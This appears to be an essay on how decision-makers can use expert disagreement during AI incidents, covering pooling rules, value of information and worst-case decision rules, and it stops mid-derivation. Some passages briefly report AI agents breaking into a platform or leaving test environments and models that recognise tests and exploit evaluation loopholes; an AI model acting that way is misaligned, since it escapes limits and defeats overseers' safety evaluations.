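# Expert disagreement as a guide to action in fast-moving AI crises

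## The decision problem and the terms it needs

Expert disagreement occurs when people with relevant knowledge give answers to the same question that cannot all be true. It is routine in science, where there is usually time to work through it, but governments and companies sometimes lack that time. When an AI system does harm, or turns out far more capable than expected, a laboratory or a minister may have hours or days to decide whether to leave the system running, limit it or switch it off, and the experts they consult often contradict each other. Decision-makers then have to judge how much the disagreement is worth as evidence, and whether it should change how strongly they respond, when they respond or what they try to find out first.

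*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies already face this dilemma. In 2025, several tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models would give such help, and the companies chose a response between releasing as planned and holding back: they released the models with additional safeguards.

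Experts usually split into more than two camps, so a minister who consults six people may well hear six positions. In September 2026, as worries about AI evading human control grew, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the technology industry was divided over calls for a coordinated slowdown. Ten days later, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies.

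### Incidents and capability surprises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people set for it. A capability surprise is the discovery that an AI system can do something important that most experts did not yet expect. Both kinds of event happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and people discovered what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could do.

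Official definitions of an incident are often narrower. In an OECD paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve the word for events that lead to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. They use "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses. By their wording, an AI agent that leaves its test environment and damages nothing has produced a hazard. The wider sense of "incident" suits an emergency better, because in the first hours the people in charge often do not know whether the agent has damaged anything.

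After an incident, experts argue about what the system did, why, and whether it is still doing it. Much of the answer is in logs and other records. After a capability surprise, there may be no harm to investigate, and experts argue about who could use the new ability, how soon other systems will have it, and whether defenders can prepare in time. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, borrows two terms from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that fit this contrast: factual uncertainty, which is about the state of the world, and possibilistic uncertainty, which is about what is or will be possible. More facts may resolve factual uncertainty without settling what is possible. One event can raise both kinds, since an incident may be the first sign that a system has an ability nobody had tested for.

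It is hard to schedule safety reviews around surprises in AI. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had, so many risks that have not yet appeared could appear quickly. Surprises can also occur without a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not depend on advances in the underlying model. For example, a system can become more capable without retraining if it spends more computing power on each answer, a technique that Bengio and colleagues credit with large gains on complex reasoning tasks. A system that passed its safety review in spring may therefore show unexpected abilities in autumn, without a new release for which a regulator could have scheduled a second review.

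### Four sources of disagreement

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) lists ten causes of expert disagreement, drawn from earlier literature and a small set of interviews. Most of its examples come from health and nutrition. A coarser division into four kinds is more useful to someone who must act soon, because each kind calls for a different remedy.

Experts may disagree because they have different information. One may have read the AI system's logs, while another has read only the company's press statement. This is common in AI, where developers often control key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Similarly, researchers who study whether social media harms children often lack full access to the companies' data, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Even experts disagree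 over whether social media is bad for kids* (2025). New evidence can resolve this kind of disagreement. Often that evidence already exists, so the remedy is to share it with all the experts.

Experts may also have different models of how the world works. After reading the same logs, one may expect criminals to copy the attack within days, while another expects defenders to block it first. Evidence can narrow this disagreement too, but only if the two models lead to different predictions about it. A test result that both experts expected gives neither a reason to change their mind.

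Sometimes experts use the same word for different things. One says that an AI agent "escaped" because it reached the internet, and another denies it because the agent never copied itself to an outside computer. They need an agreed definition rather than more data about the agent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suspects that part of the disagreement over AI catastrophe comes from imprecise terms, starting with how much destruction counts as a catastrophe. Describing agents in human terms adds to the confusion. Josh Marshall, a journalist and self-described neophyte in the field, describes a simple remedy in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, which is to set aside what an agent supposedly wanted and ask what the program did. Claims can also confuse readers when they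 do not conflict. Deroover and colleagues give the example of one source that calls coffee bad for the heart and another that says it prevents diabetes. Both could be right, but the reader still does not know whether to drink it.

Finally, experts may differ in their values or interests. Two experts might agree that a model carries a 5 per cent risk of serious harm, but only one might consider it acceptable for the sake of the hospitals that rely on the model. No measurement of the risk would settle their disagreement. Interests, however, can distort what experts report as fact. Marshall points out that a regulated slowdown would partly freeze the lead of the largest AI laboratories, which gives them a financial reason to favour one. Their warnings may still be true, but this incentive is a reason to ask for the underlying records, which can help show whether the warnings are justified.

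*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) measured how much each source contributes to disagreement about AI. The study used several language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form American interview show, between 2018 and early 2026. It paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic, found the premises that contradicted each other, and separated root contradictions from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, 40 per cent of the root contradictions concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts, 11 per cent values and 4 per cent definitions.

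In one of their pairs, for example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers permanent control of a superintelligent system impossible. Neither would accept human extinction, and they do not dispute how far AI has come today. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether the world could recover from a failure. In a dispute about AI companions, by contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that Eugenia Kuyda, who builds such companions, takes it to be, but he does not dispute the reductions in loneliness she has measured.

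These shares come from a slow public debate in which most speakers know the same facts. In the first hours of an incident, when perhaps a dozen people have seen the logs, missing information probably explains more of the disagreement, and differing models explain less. The classification also depends on the judgement of language models. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only what the guests had argued, not how their disagreements were sorted into types.

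The literature is fairly consistent about which disagreements evidence can help resolve. Koçak and colleagues expect forecasts to converge as evidence accumulates and causal disputes to narrow through research and critical tests, while disputes over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. Nordström likewise holds that agreement on definitions can reduce linguistic uncertainty but does not commonly reduce uncertainty about values. In a crisis that leaves three days to decide, evidence that accumulates over years is no use, so a test has to produce results in the time that remains. Some uncertainty also remains after any amount of research. Deroover and colleagues distinguish gaps in knowledge, which better methods can shrink, from the randomness of the world, which they cannot.

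Outsiders easily confuse the sources of expert disagreement. Studies that Deroover and colleagues review found that laypeople explain it with a narrow set of reasons and have trouble telling differences in competence from differences in research method. An official who hears two experts disagree may conclude that one is incompetent or corrupt when they have only read different documents.

### Dispersion, individual uncertainty and shared error

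Four more terms describe a panel of experts. Dispersion is how far apart the experts' estimates of the same quantity are. Statisticians measure it by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, or by the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle half of the estimates. One extreme opinion can greatly increase the variance but hardly changes the interquartile range. Individual uncertainty is how unsure one expert is, as shown by the width of the range that expert gives. A shared error is a mistake that all the experts make, so dispersion does not reveal it. A pooled forecast is a single probability computed from several experts' probabilities, for instance by taking their mean or median.

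Three invented panels show why these need separate names. In each panel, three experts estimate the probability that a new model can break into a computer network picked at random from a set of 1,000 test networks. Each expert gives a best estimate, followed by a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. A week later, testers run the model against all 1,000 networks, and it breaks into half of them.

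| Panel | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and each is unsure | 18% (2–65) | 20% (3–70) | 22% (3–70) | 20% | 50% |
| They disagree, and each is sure | 2% (1–4) | 8% (6–11) | 50% (46–54) | 20% | 50% |
| They agree, and all are wrong | 19% (17–21) | 20% (18–22) | 21% (19–23) | 20% | 50% |

The average is 20 per cent in every panel, so someone who sees only the pooled forecast cannot tell the panels apart. The experts' best estimates are enough to identify the panel that disagrees. Its ranges do not overlap, so anyone can know before the test begins that at least two of its three experts are wrong. The other two panels look nearly alike until the experts state their ranges. Wide ranges show that the answer could be far from 20 per cent. The experts who are sure and agree give answers that contain no sign of their mistake.

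Such a mistake can happen simply if all three relied on the same pre-release test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Experts who base their estimates on the same flawed test will agree closely, but their agreement adds little information beyond the test result.

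A single probability hides how uncertain an expert is, much as an average hides the spread of the values behind it. Lohn splits an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has a complete picture and gives a probability of 25 per cent. An expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing, but the little evidence there is runs three to one against catastrophe, so this expert also gives 25 per cent. Lohn wants officials to ask, whenever they discuss such a risk, how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

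Lohn goes further and considers probability a poor tool for existential risk from AI, where uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. That argument is weaker for a question about one model over the next month, since testers can check some of the facts and the outcome will soon be known. The two extra questions take little effort either way.

### Six forecasts and four answers

In another invented case, a laboratory has opened access to a new model, and outside testers report that it can do something nobody had planned for. The laboratory asks six experts for the probability of serious harm within 30 days if access stays open. So that all six answer the same question, it first defines "serious harm" along the lines of the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which includes a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The experts answer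 1, 2, 5, 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

Each expert has given a single number, so the laboratory can see the dispersion but not the individual uncertainty. It does not know which of the four sources explains the gap between 1 and 60. The forecasts are also conditional on access staying open, so if the laboratory closes access today, it may never learn who was right. The laboratory can leave access open, close it, or impose a temporary restriction, meaning a limit that it can lift soon with known losses and that gives it time to run a test.

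There are four answers to what it should do with the split:

- Restrict access when experts split, on the view that a wide spread is itself a sign of danger.
- Wait until they agree, and leave access open in the meantime.
- Ignore the split, compute a pooled forecast and act on that number alone.
- Use the split to choose what to test first, starting with the question that divides the experts and bears on the decision.

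## What theory says disagreement should change

Philosophers have studied how people should change their beliefs when someone equally competent disagrees with them, and decision theorists have studied how people should act when the probabilities are in dispute. A laboratory with six conflicting forecasts needs both bodies of work, because disagreement may change the best action even when it leaves the best estimate of a risk unchanged.

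### Disagreement between equals

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen argues that each should give the two answers roughly equal credence. He also argues that two weather forecasters with equally good records, who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 per cent, should each move towards the other's estimate. Philosophers call this the conciliatory view.

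Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view by showing what follows from denying it. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, that friend could be almost certain of being the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. Elga considers this absurd, so he concludes that each friend should be only 50 per cent confident of being right when they disagree.

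The equal weight view allows people to dismiss some opinions. Under Elga's full definition, people should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question and estimate their chance of being right if a disagreement arose in those circumstances. That estimate should be their confidence in being right once the disagreement occurs. If one friend at the restaurant had announced a share of $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reject it. Christensen explains that this is not special pleading, because checking a share against the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it. An AI expert may likewise discount a colleague who has not seen the system's logs, but not merely because the colleague's forecast is different.

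Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that equal weighting ignores the evidence the two people started from. Suppose they read the same file and come away 80 and 20 per cent confident of a hypothesis, when the file supports 20 per cent. The equal weight view moves both to 50, as it would if the file supported 80. In another of Kelly's cases the file supports 30 per cent, but the readers arrive at 70 and 90. They compare notes and settle on 80. On the equal weight view, their confidence is now reasonable, even though both overrated the evidence and talking only made them feel surer of their error. Kelly does accept that disagreement is evidence. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less confident if one colleague after another independently judges it unsound.

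The conciliatory view remains disputed. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a later defence, acknowledges that the view has received largely negative attention. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that the equal weight view counts against itself, since its supporters should doubt it when competent philosophers reject it, as some do.

Much of this dispute does not affect an official who has not seen the evidence. Kelly grants that a third party who knows only that two equally well-informed people assign probabilities of 20 and 80 per cent can do no better than choose 50. A minister in the first hour of an incident is in roughly that position. A laboratory's own engineers can read the logs, however, and Kelly's objection gives them a reason to do so before they average anyone's opinions.

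Sometimes the person asking for advice knows something the expert does not. Elga imagines a listener who has secretly seeded the clouds and then hears a forecaster give a 5 per cent chance of rain. The listener should not adopt the 5 per cent, but the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if the adviser's probabilities are P′ and the listener's extra information is X, the listener's own probability for a hypothesis H should be:

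P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

A laboratory can send the outside expert the logs or, if they are confidential, ask a conditional question such as "What would your forecast be if the agent had held an administrator's password for two days?" Either way, the resulting forecast is more useful than one the expert made without the information.

Elga's account also suggests that experts in opposing camps will be slow to converge. He considers two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected questions, such as whether humans have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions, so she does not think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga uses the case to show that the equal weight view does not require people to suspend judgement on every controversy. But if AI experts' opinions about risk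 are connected in the same way, each camp will discount the other's judgement, and a laboratory that leaves access open until they agree may wait a long time.

### Judging the experts within hours

An official who cannot assess the evidence can still assess the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, third parties' assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. Goldman sets no deadline for the choice, but some of this evidence takes much longer to gather than the rest.

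The quickest check comes from Goldman's comparison with a courtroom. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and had good eyesight. In an AI incident, the equivalent is to ask each expert which logs and test results they have read. This takes minutes and shows how much of the disagreement could come from missing information.

Officials can also look up experts' financial interests in minutes. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In an AI emergency, however, the people who know most about the system usually work for its developer, so an official who ignores everyone with a financial interest may exclude the only people who have seen the logs.

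Credentials are just as easy to find but less useful. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that its holder has mastered what they consider the field's facts and methods. After a capability surprise, some of those supposed facts have turned out to be wrong. A doctorate in computer security still shows that someone can read an attack log, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict how soon criminals will have the new capability.

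Listening to the experts argue takes an hour or two. Goldman notes that a listener who can check the premises and reasoning may accept the conclusion directly. Without being able to check them, a listener may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick and polished replies are a poor guide, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. An official could reduce the advantage of practised speakers by having the two experts exchange short written replies.

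The number of experts on each side counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the evidence, even if the guru is reliable. Suppose expert X believes H. The agreement of a second expert, Y, adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false:

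P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose an official begins with a 10 per cent probability of danger, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is three times as likely to raise an alarm if the danger is real than if it is not. One alarm raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A second alarm, from someone equally reliable who investigated separately, raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. If the second expert only repeated the first, the probability stays at 25 per cent. In the early hours of an incident, many commentators may be relying on one post by one person, so an official should ask how each commentator reached their view before counting it as separate evidence.

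Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can check them without understanding the field. Anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly, even though few people could make the prediction themselves. But he concedes that laypeople can only occasionally obtain such records, and a crisis makes this harder because it leaves no time to build one. A laboratory can weight its experts by past performance only if it tested them beforehand. The record should also concern similar questions, since someone who has correctly predicted benchmark scores for years may have no special skill at predicting what criminals will do.

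Some philosophers doubt that such methods help laypeople much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it, though it agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves. An official working to a deadline can accept much of this doubt and still find the checks worthwhile. They can expose people who are repeating each other or have not seen the evidence, even if they don't identify the right expert.

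### One panel, three pooled forecasts

Suppose that after these checks the laboratory has no reason to prefer any of its six experts, whose forecasts of serious harm within 30 days are 1, 2, 5, 20, 40 and 60 per cent. It still has to turn those forecasts into a decision. Christensen describes a similar step in medicine. Two equally good doctors disagree about a diagnosis that would call for an excruciatingly painful treatment. One is 65 per cent confident of the diagnosis and the other 35 per cent. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the more confident doctor to prescribe the treatment based on that 65 per cent. If both doctors move to 50 per cent, whether they should prescribe the treatment depends on how painful it is and how likely the patient is to die without it.

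The laboratory therefore needs to estimate losses as well as probabilities. Suppose serious harm would be a loss of 100 units, and a 30-day restriction that is certain to prevent it would be a loss of 15, mostly in lost service to users. If the probability of harm is p, leaving access open has an expected loss of 100 × p, which equals the loss from the restriction when p is 15 per cent. This is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. The threshold would double to 30 per cent if the restriction prevented only half of the expected harm.

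Three common ways of pooling the forecasts lead to two different actions:

| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast | Action at a 15 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.3% | Restrict |
| Median | 12.5% | Leave open |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.6% | Leave open |

To calculate the last of these, the laboratory converts each probability into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the six odds together, takes the sixth root and converts the result back into a probability. The experts' knowledge is the same in every row of the table, so whether users keep their access depends only on how the laboratory combines the probabilities.

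The case for the mean is clearest when one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a bridge will collapse tonight at 50 per cent and another puts it at one in a trillion. The mean is 25 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. Someone who thinks the engineers are equally likely to be right should not cross the bridge. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, uses a milder example where two experts say 1 and 10 per cent. The mean is 5.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds, which the essay describes as a popular answer, is 3.2 per cent.

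The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when each expert has part of the evidence and none has a wholly mistaken picture. Unlike the mean, it gives the same result whether the laboratory pools the forecasts before or after updating them on news that changes every expert's odds by the same factor. If the news doubles the odds of harm, the geometric mean gives 19.1 per cent either way, while the mean gives 30.2 per cent if the laboratory updates first and 35.2 per cent if it pools first. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that more than 1,300 forecasters had answered, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the mean or the median. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, which is seldom possible with forecasts of rare disasters.

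The drawback of the geometric mean is that it responds strongly to anyone who is nearly certain. If the least worried of the six experts said 0.01 per cent instead of 1, the geometric mean would fall from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent, while the mean would hardly change. If the most worried said 99 per cent instead of 60, the geometric mean would rise to 19.2 per cent and cross the threshold. The median stays at 12.5 per cent in both cases. It is a sensible choice when the laboratory suspects that someone is careless or exaggerating, but it gives one expert's extreme warning no more weight than a mild one, even when the extreme warning is well founded.

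### What it is worth to find out who is right

The pooled forecasts only help the laboratory choose between restricting access for 30 days and leaving it open. The laboratory could also gather more information before choosing. The value of information is how much answering a question before making a decision is expected to improve that decision.

The six forecasts fall into a low camp (1, 2 and 5 per cent), with a mean of 2.7 per cent, and a high camp (20, 40 and 60 per cent), with a mean of 40 per cent. Suppose the camps disagree about one thing, such as whether the model can carry out the dangerous task without expert help, and the laboratory considers them equally likely to be right. Its overall probability is then 21.3 per cent, the same as the mean of all six forecasts. If the laboratory has to act now, it restricts access at a cost of 15.

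If the laboratory could first learn which camp is right, it would leave access open when the low camp is right, at an expected cost of 2.7, and restrict it when the high camp is right, at a cost of 15. Each camp is right half the time, so the average cost is 8.8, and knowing which is right is worth 15 − 8.8, or 6.2 units. If a test took three days and the laboratory restricted access in the meantime, that would add 1.5 at the same daily rate as the longer restriction. The total would be 10.3, well below the 15 it would cost to restrict access for the full month without a test.

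The case for running the test depends less on the pooling rule than the choice between restricting access and leaving it open does. Someone who trusts the geometric mean of 10.6 per cent in effect gives the high camp a weight of about 21 per cent instead of 50. Without a test, that person would leave access open, but they would still value the test's answer at 5.3 units. Someone who trusts the median would value it at 6.6. The test is worth its cost of 1.5 units to anyone who gives the high camp a weight between about 6 and 88 per cent, so people can agree to run it even if they disagree about the probability of harm or how to average the estimates.

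They may still disagree about what to do while it runs. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, three days of open access carry an expected loss of 2.1 at a probability of 21.3 per cent, and 1.1 at 10.6 per cent. A temporary restriction carries a loss of 1.5, so it is better at the higher probability and worse at the lower one. But at either probability, the two options now differ by less than one unit.

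Now suppose all six experts had said 21.3 per cent for the same reasons. The pooled forecast and the threshold would be unchanged, and the laboratory would restrict access as before. But this test would be worth nothing, because there would be no camps to tell apart. Disagreement changes the best action without changing the mean, because it shows the laboratory where an answer could alter its decision. If the six experts share an error, a different test, aimed at the assumption they have in common, could still be the most valuable one available, but the laboratory couldn't tell from their forecasts what to test.

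The calculation rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the test can show which camp is right. A perfect test is worth 6.2 units, but one that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 2.4, and below 75 per cent the test is no longer worth three days of restriction. That standard is hard to meet when some models can tell they are being tested.

The test also has to finish in time. If three days become ten, the temporary restriction loses 5 units, which cancels most of the benefit. Finally, the laboratory has to be able and willing to lift the restriction. If customers leave for good on the first day, or if no manager will take responsibility for reopening access, a restriction planned for three days is in effect a long one. The loss would be about as large as from restricting access for the month, and the test result would change nothing.

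### When nobody trusts the probabilities

It may seem arbitrary to treat the two camps as equally likely to be right. Some decision rules avoid giving them weights at all.

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The decision-maker works out each option's expected result under the least favourable probability in the set, then chooses the option with the best such result. With the six forecasts, the least favourable probability for leaving access open is 60 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 60. Restricting access gives a loss of 15 whichever forecast is right, so a decision-maker using maxmin would restrict access.

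Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best choice the decision-maker could have made knowing which forecast was right. If the laboratory leaves access open and the 60 per cent forecast is right, its expected cost is 60 when restricting access would have cost 15, a regret of 45. If it restricts access and the 1 per cent forecast is right, its cost is 15 when leaving access open would have had an expected cost of 1, a regret of 14. The restriction has the smaller maximum regret, so both rules favour it here. The rules can favour different options when the experts are less alarmed. If the highest forecast were 20 per cent, maxmin would still favour the restriction, since 20 is more than 15. Minimax regret would favour leaving access open, because its largest regret would be 5, compared with 14 for the restriction.

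The rules differ most over whether to test. The following table compares the options under each camp's mean forecast, assuming a perfect test. It adds the losses from the three-day restriction even when a longer restriction follows.

| Option | Cost if the low camp is right | Cost if the high camp is right | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave access open | 2.7 | 40 | 21.3 | 25 |
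| Restrict for 30 days | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12.3 |
| Restrict for 3 days, test, then choose | 4.2 | 16.5 | 10.3 | 1.5 |

Testing first has by far the lowest average loss and the smallest maximum regret. Maxmin still ranks restricting at once higher, because its worst case is 15 rather than 16.5. If the three days count towards the 30, the worst cases are equal and maxmin ranks the two options the same. Either way, maxmin leaves out the main benefit of testing, which is the chance of learning that the danger is small.

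None of these rules treats a wide spread of forecasts as a danger in itself. Maxmin can look like a formal version of the first answer to the laboratory's problem, which was to restrict access whenever experts split, but it responds only to the highest forecast. It would favour a restriction if all six experts agreed on 20 per cent, and would favour leaving access open if their forecasts ranged from 1 to 14 per cent.

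In *Rational policymaking during a pandemic* (2021), the economist Loïc Berger and colleagues, including Gilboa and several public health researchers, apply such ideas to COVID-19. They divide a policymaker's uncertainty into three layers. The first is uncertainty within a model, such as how many people will fall ill if its assumptions are correct. The second is uncertainty across models, when several give different results and nobody knows which is best. The third is uncertainty about the models themselves, since all of them simplify and may leave out something important. Berger and his colleagues argue that using decision theory, even informally, would make policymaking more transparent and responsible.

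The same layers of uncertainty apply to the laboratory. In the first layer, an expert who forecasts a 40 per cent chance of harm does not know whether harm will occur, even if the forecast is well founded. The gap between the camps is the second layer, uncertainty across models, and an error that the camps share belongs to the third. The paper argues how governments should decide but does not test whether those that decided this way did better.

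*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends a related approach for AI called robust decision making. Analysts examine how each candidate plan performs in hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Mengesha contrasts this with "predict-then-act" planning, which depends on an accurate forecast and tends to end in gridlock when people cannot agree on one, or in overconfidence when they do. With only six forecasts, a small version of the analysis fits on one page. If the test reliably shows whether the risk is above the threshold, testing first is never more than 1.5 units worse than the best choice, whichever expert is right. A full analysis takes much longer than three days, so a laboratory would have to prepare it before a crisis.

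### Choices that cannot be undone

In the examples so far, a laboratory that leaves access open today can close it next week. But some choices are final. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy.

Two papers from 1974 explain why irreversibility matters even to someone who does not mind taking risks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They found that if better information is on its way, an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because the decision-maker can no longer use that information. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open its option value.

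Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to publish its model's weights, with the same costs as before, and trusts the pooled forecast of 10.6 per cent. If it must choose now, it publishes, because publishing has an expected cost of 10.6 and withholding the weights costs 15. If it can withhold the weights for three days and run the test, its expected cost is 6.8, including the delay. It should therefore wait, even though its forecast is below the threshold. A forecast that justifies leaving access open for now may not justify publishing the weights.

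This argument supports putting off only whichever step is hard to reverse, so it does not support leaving access open until the experts agree. It also depends on learning something in the meantime. If no test is available and nothing will become clearer, waiting has drawbacks and no benefit.

Irreversibility can also count against restriction. If hospitals depend on the model, three days without it may cause patients harm that cannot be reversed. The laboratory would have to count this harm against the restriction or look for a narrower one, such as blocking the dangerous task for new users while hospitals keep their access. A narrower restriction is easier to justify on a disputed forecast, provided it still stops the harm that the high camp fears.

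### Objections to acting on disagreement

Critics of worst-case rules object that they let the most extreme expert determine the decision. If five experts put the risk at 1 per cent and a sixth at 16, maxmin favours a 30-day restriction, although the mean is only 3.5 per cent. A defender can reply that the rule should consider only forecasts that someone can support with evidence. That helps, but somebody then has to decide which forecasts qualify, and that decision is open to the same dispute.

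Calculating the value of information is a more sensible way to handle lone dissenters, because it includes how much they would change the decision if they were right. Suppose the laboratory gives the sixth expert a one-in-six chance of being right. If that expert's estimate is 16 per cent, only just above the threshold, finding out whether it is right is worth about 0.2 units, too little to justify a three-day restriction. If the estimate is 60 per cent, finding out is worth 7.5 units, and the restriction is justified even though five out of six experts see almost no danger. A lone expert's estimate can then justify a short delay and a test, but not a month-long restriction.

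A second objection is that equal weights let whoever chooses the experts sway the result. If the laboratory invited three more experts who also said 1 per cent, the mean would fall from 21.3 to 14.6 per cent, below the threshold, and the laboratory would leave access open even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. Goldman's condition on independence partly answers this objection, because three people who repeat an existing view should not count as three more pieces of evidence. A laboratory can apply the condition by counting lines of reasoning instead of people. Weights based on tested performance would also help, if the laboratory has them.

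The decision to run a test is harder to rig in this way. With the three extra experts counted in full, the high camp has a third of the weight, and the laboratory would now leave access open if it had to choose at once. But learning the answer to the disputed question is worth 8.3 units, more than before. To make the test look pointless, an organiser would have to push the high camp's weight below about 6 per cent or leave it off the panel.

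The most serious objection is that people may manufacture disagreement if they know it will affect the decision. The tobacco industry is the best-known example. As evidence grew that smoking causes cancer, cigarette companies funded research and publicity that made the question seem open. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". If the rule is to wait until experts agree, anyone who profits while access stays open has a reason to use this tactic. The developer's competitors have a reason to use it if the rule is to restrict access when experts disagree, and they need only find someone with an alarming forecast. Using the mean forecast instead does not solve the problem, since one exaggerated forecast can move the mean across the threshold.

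Using disagreement to choose a test limits what a manipulator can gain. In the example, a false alarm leads to a three-day restriction that loses 1.5 units, instead of a month-long one that loses 15. A false alarm can also damage the track record of the person who raised it, if the laboratory asks each side before the test to write down what result it expects and what result would change its mind. An expert who has no answer gives the laboratory little reason to run the test. The protection is only partial, because ten false alarms in a row would lose as much as the long restriction. The laboratory would therefore need to become harder to persuade after each false alarm from the same source.

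Mengesha observes that organisations that cannot agree on probabilities can still disclose in advance how they would respond to particular events, and proposes that they lose money if they then fail to act. If a company has already said which test result would make it restrict access, it gains less from creating confusion about the probabilities once that result appears.

A manipulator can still choose a claim that no quick test can check, such as a prediction about what foreign governments will do with the model in a year. Honest experts also make such claims, and some of the claims will be right. The laboratory must then rely on its pooled forecast and its threshold. It is safer if it chose its pooling rule before anyone knew which side the rule would favour.

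## Whether a wide spread of forecasts predicts large errors

The six forecasts in the laboratory's example range from 1 to 60 per cent, with a mean of 21.3 per cent. Most people would trust that mean less than the mean of six forecasts all close to 21 per cent. Whether they are right depends on what kind of error causes the spread. Economists have studied this question using surveys that go back to 1968.

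### The arithmetic of averaging

A common score for a forecast is its squared error. When the forecast is a probability, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who said 60 per cent has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if harm occurs and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower is better. The following identity holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

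To see why, call one expert's forecast f, the mean m and the outcome y. The expert's error is the sum of two gaps:

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared gaps plus twice their product. Averaging over the experts removes the product, because the gaps above the mean cancel those below it. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of their mean, which is the same identity rearranged.

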